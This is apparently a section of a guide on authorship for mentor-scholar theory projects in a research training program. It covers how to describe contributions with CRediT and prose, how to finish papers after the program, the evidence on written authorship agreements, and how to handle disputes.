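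### How should the paper describe who did what?

Many journals use CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, to describe contributions. Its 14 roles are conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation, methodology, project administration, resources, software, supervision, validation, visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing. Rosener, in *Responsible Authorship and Publishing*, suggests using CRediT to reduce ambiguity.

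The list suits experiments better than theorems. "Investigation" means doing experiments or collecting evidence, and "formal analysis" means applying mathematical or other formal techniques to a study's data. A proof usually has no data. The nearest matches are these:

| Contribution | Nearest CRediT role | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Conceptualization or methodology | Either role could also cover much smaller contributions |
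| Conjecture | Conceptualization | Poorly, since a vague question falls under the same role |
| Key lemma | Formal analysis | Poorly, since the role is about data |
| Rest of the proof | Formal analysis | Poorly, since it looks the same as the key lemma |
| Checking the proof | Validation | Fairly well, though the role is mainly about reproducing results |
| Writing | Original draft, or reviewing and editing | Well |

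A few sentences would tell readers more. Imagine that Young, a mentor, and Baker, a scholar, publish a theorem about an agent whose advisers all make occasional mistakes. Their contribution statement could be:

> Young introduced the definitions in Section 2 and conjectured Theorem 1. Baker found and proved the key lemma, Lemma 5, and completed the proof of the theorem after correcting an outline by Young. Baker wrote the paper, Young revised the introduction, and both authors checked all the proofs.

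With CRediT alone, Young would be credited with conceptualization and Baker with formal analysis, so readers couldn't tell that Baker had found the lemma as well as worked out the details. If the lemma came out of a discussion, the statement can credit it to both.

People don't report contributions very reliably from memory. *A Systematic Review of Research on the Meaning, Ethics and Practices of Authorship*, published in 2011, covered two randomized studies and a test-retest study of medical journals' declaration forms, and concluded that the forms were unreliable. The scholar should therefore draft the contribution statement from dated notes while the work is fresh, and the mentor should correct it. If the mentor drafts it, the scholar may hesitate to ask for more credit.

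### Who finishes the paper after the program?

The extension at MATS typically begins about two weeks after the main program ends, which leaves little time to plan for an unfinished paper. Before the symposium, the mentor and scholar should agree on a date for a complete draft and a fallback if they miss it. For example, the scholar could post the lemmas already proved and state the rest as a conjecture, so that there is something to cite in a job application.

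Medical educators have a similar problem when trainees graduate. *Strategies for Navigating Authorship* recommends working out early whether a trainee can continue, keeping files where everyone can still open them, and planning for a successor. In a theory project, the succession plan should cover who will be an author if next year's scholar proves the missing lemmas. The simplest rule is that the first scholar remains an author as long as the final proof uses a lemma they proved.

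Sometimes a co-author stops answering. The Charlotte form has spaces for two email addresses per person, because people change institutions. It also has a clause under which a co-author who stops taking part in discussions about publication loses authorship after an agreed time. The form gives twelve months as reasonable in most cases but allows a shorter period. A scholar applying for jobs can't wait a year for a silent mentor, so three months seems more sensible.

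Removing a co-author who stops replying works badly for a proof. Suppose a scholar proves two of four lemmas and disappears. The mentor can't present those lemmas as their own, or add the scholar as an author without consent. The scholar can solve this by consenting in advance. The agreement might let the mentor publish after three months of silence, with the scholar as co-author and the two lemmas credited to the scholar. If the journal follows the medical editors' rules, every author must approve the final version, so the mentor would have to credit the lemmas in the text instead of listing the scholar as an author.

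The same clause should also let the scholar publish if the mentor goes silent, crediting the mentor's conjecture and definitions.

### Do written agreements prevent disputes?

Authorship disputes are common. *Resolving authorship disputes by mediation and arbitration* reports that studies usually find that between a third and two-thirds of researchers have been involved in one. The UK Research Integrity Office's *Authorship workshops summary of proceedings* notes that 23% of enquiries to the office's advisory service in 2023 were about authorship.

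There is little evidence that written agreements reduce the number of disputes. One biomedical training program introduced an agreement and compared trainees' survey answers from 2017 and 2020, with 65 trainees taking part. Tension over meeting deadlines fell significantly (*p* = 0.010). This is encouraging, but the result concerns deadlines rather than authorship, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

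In a larger evaluation at Charlotte, 185 graduate students, mostly in science and engineering, took an online course, and 118 faculty mentors also participated. Demeter reports that the students knew more about authorship afterwards, felt more confident about navigating it and worried less about conflict. Some students also attended a workshop, but this made no difference to the results. About 95% of participants said they were likely to start a conversation about authorship with collaborators.

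These results don't separate the effect of the course from that of the form, and they concern knowledge and feelings, not the number of disputes. Rasmussen, Banks, Demeter and colleagues (2023), in *Authorship agreements benefit researchers and research culture*, judged that the form had made a positive difference, but they had designed it themselves and relied on participants' feedback. In a later survey, Demeter and colleagues found that attitudes to authorship on the campus had shifted after three years of training and a new university policy, but that survey can't isolate the agreement's effect either.

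The wider literature doesn't help much, because only 8 of the 118 studies in the 2011 review tested an intervention, and all 8 had methodological problems.

A better-supported reason to write things down is that a scholar can later show what the mentor agreed to. *Authorship Policies at U.S. Doctoral Universities* makes this point about authors with less power. Of the policies it reviewed, 63% recommended discussing authorship early, but only a few recommended a written agreement. Few of the policies' sections on disputes mentioned earlier agreements, so whoever hears a dispute may not give an earlier agreement much weight.

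### What can a research manager or other third party do?

A scholar may sign an unfair agreement because they need the mentor's endorsement. Eurodoc, which represents doctoral candidates and junior researchers in Europe, discusses a survey in which about three in ten doctoral candidates had given authorship to a person in power who hadn't earned it. Half of those had done so because that person told them to, which a written agreement would have recorded but not prevented.

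Research managers at MATS are well placed to help, because they meet weekly with most fellows and mentors. A manager could raise authorship with every pair in the second week, so that no scholar has to risk looking difficult by bringing it up. The midway research plan would be a natural place for an update. The manager could keep a copy and check that the pair has settled the byline before the mentor decides whether to endorse an extension.

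But a research manager works for a program that needs mentors to come back, and may not be able to judge a proof. MATS also has a feedback form that only its two co-executive directors can read, and a separate form for raising serious concerns with its board. It doesn't describe either form as a way to resolve authorship disputes.

UNC Charlotte has a fuller procedure. The collaborators first try to resolve the dispute themselves, using any written agreement, and can bring in a mediator who helps them talk but doesn't decide. If that fails, the dean can appoint a panel of three, including a graduate student if one is involved in the dispute. The panel's written recommendation isn't binding, but the university may treat it as evidence of the right author list if someone ignores it. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, only about 25% of American research universities had public authorship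 policies, and only 15% had a process for disputes.

A training program could manage with something smaller, such as a former scholar, a mentor from another stream and an outside mathematician who agree to respond within two weeks. The mathematician could check whether the proof depends on the mentor's lemma without knowing whether the agenda is promising.

Charlotte also prohibits retaliation against people who raise a dispute in good faith. Programs should do the same and tell scholars that a dispute won't affect their stipend or visa. Bird and colleagues warn that researchers on temporary visas may give in to unfair demands for fear of losing their status, and MATS provides visas for many of its international fellows. A lukewarm reference is much harder to prevent, because the scholar may never see it. Programs could at least offer a second reference from the research manager, who has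 followed the project every week.

### Would formal terms discourage people from sharing ideas?

Theorists often think aloud, and most of what they suggest doesn't work. If any remark could become a claim to authorship, a mentor might keep a hunch private, and a scholar might avoid asking for a hint that could turn a solo paper into a joint one. Group meetings open to outside collaborators, like Demski's, would be especially awkward. UKRIO's template suggests recording and transcribing meetings, but few people would speculate as freely while being recorded.

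Rasmussen and colleagues reply that an agreement should be a series of prompts for discussion, and advise telling everyone that it isn't a formal contract. Having no agreement can also discourage people from talking, because a scholar who doesn't know whether getting a hint means giving up sole authorship has a reason not to ask for one.

The mentor and scholar can remove that worry by agreeing that written sketches and proved lemmas count toward authorship but spoken suggestions don't. Anyone could then use an idea from a meeting and thank the person who had it. This rule will sometimes be unfair to a mentor whose best idea was a brief spoken remark. Mentors with permanent jobs can accept that more easily than mentors who need the publications, who may reasonably want an exception for a remark that turns out to contain the whole proof.
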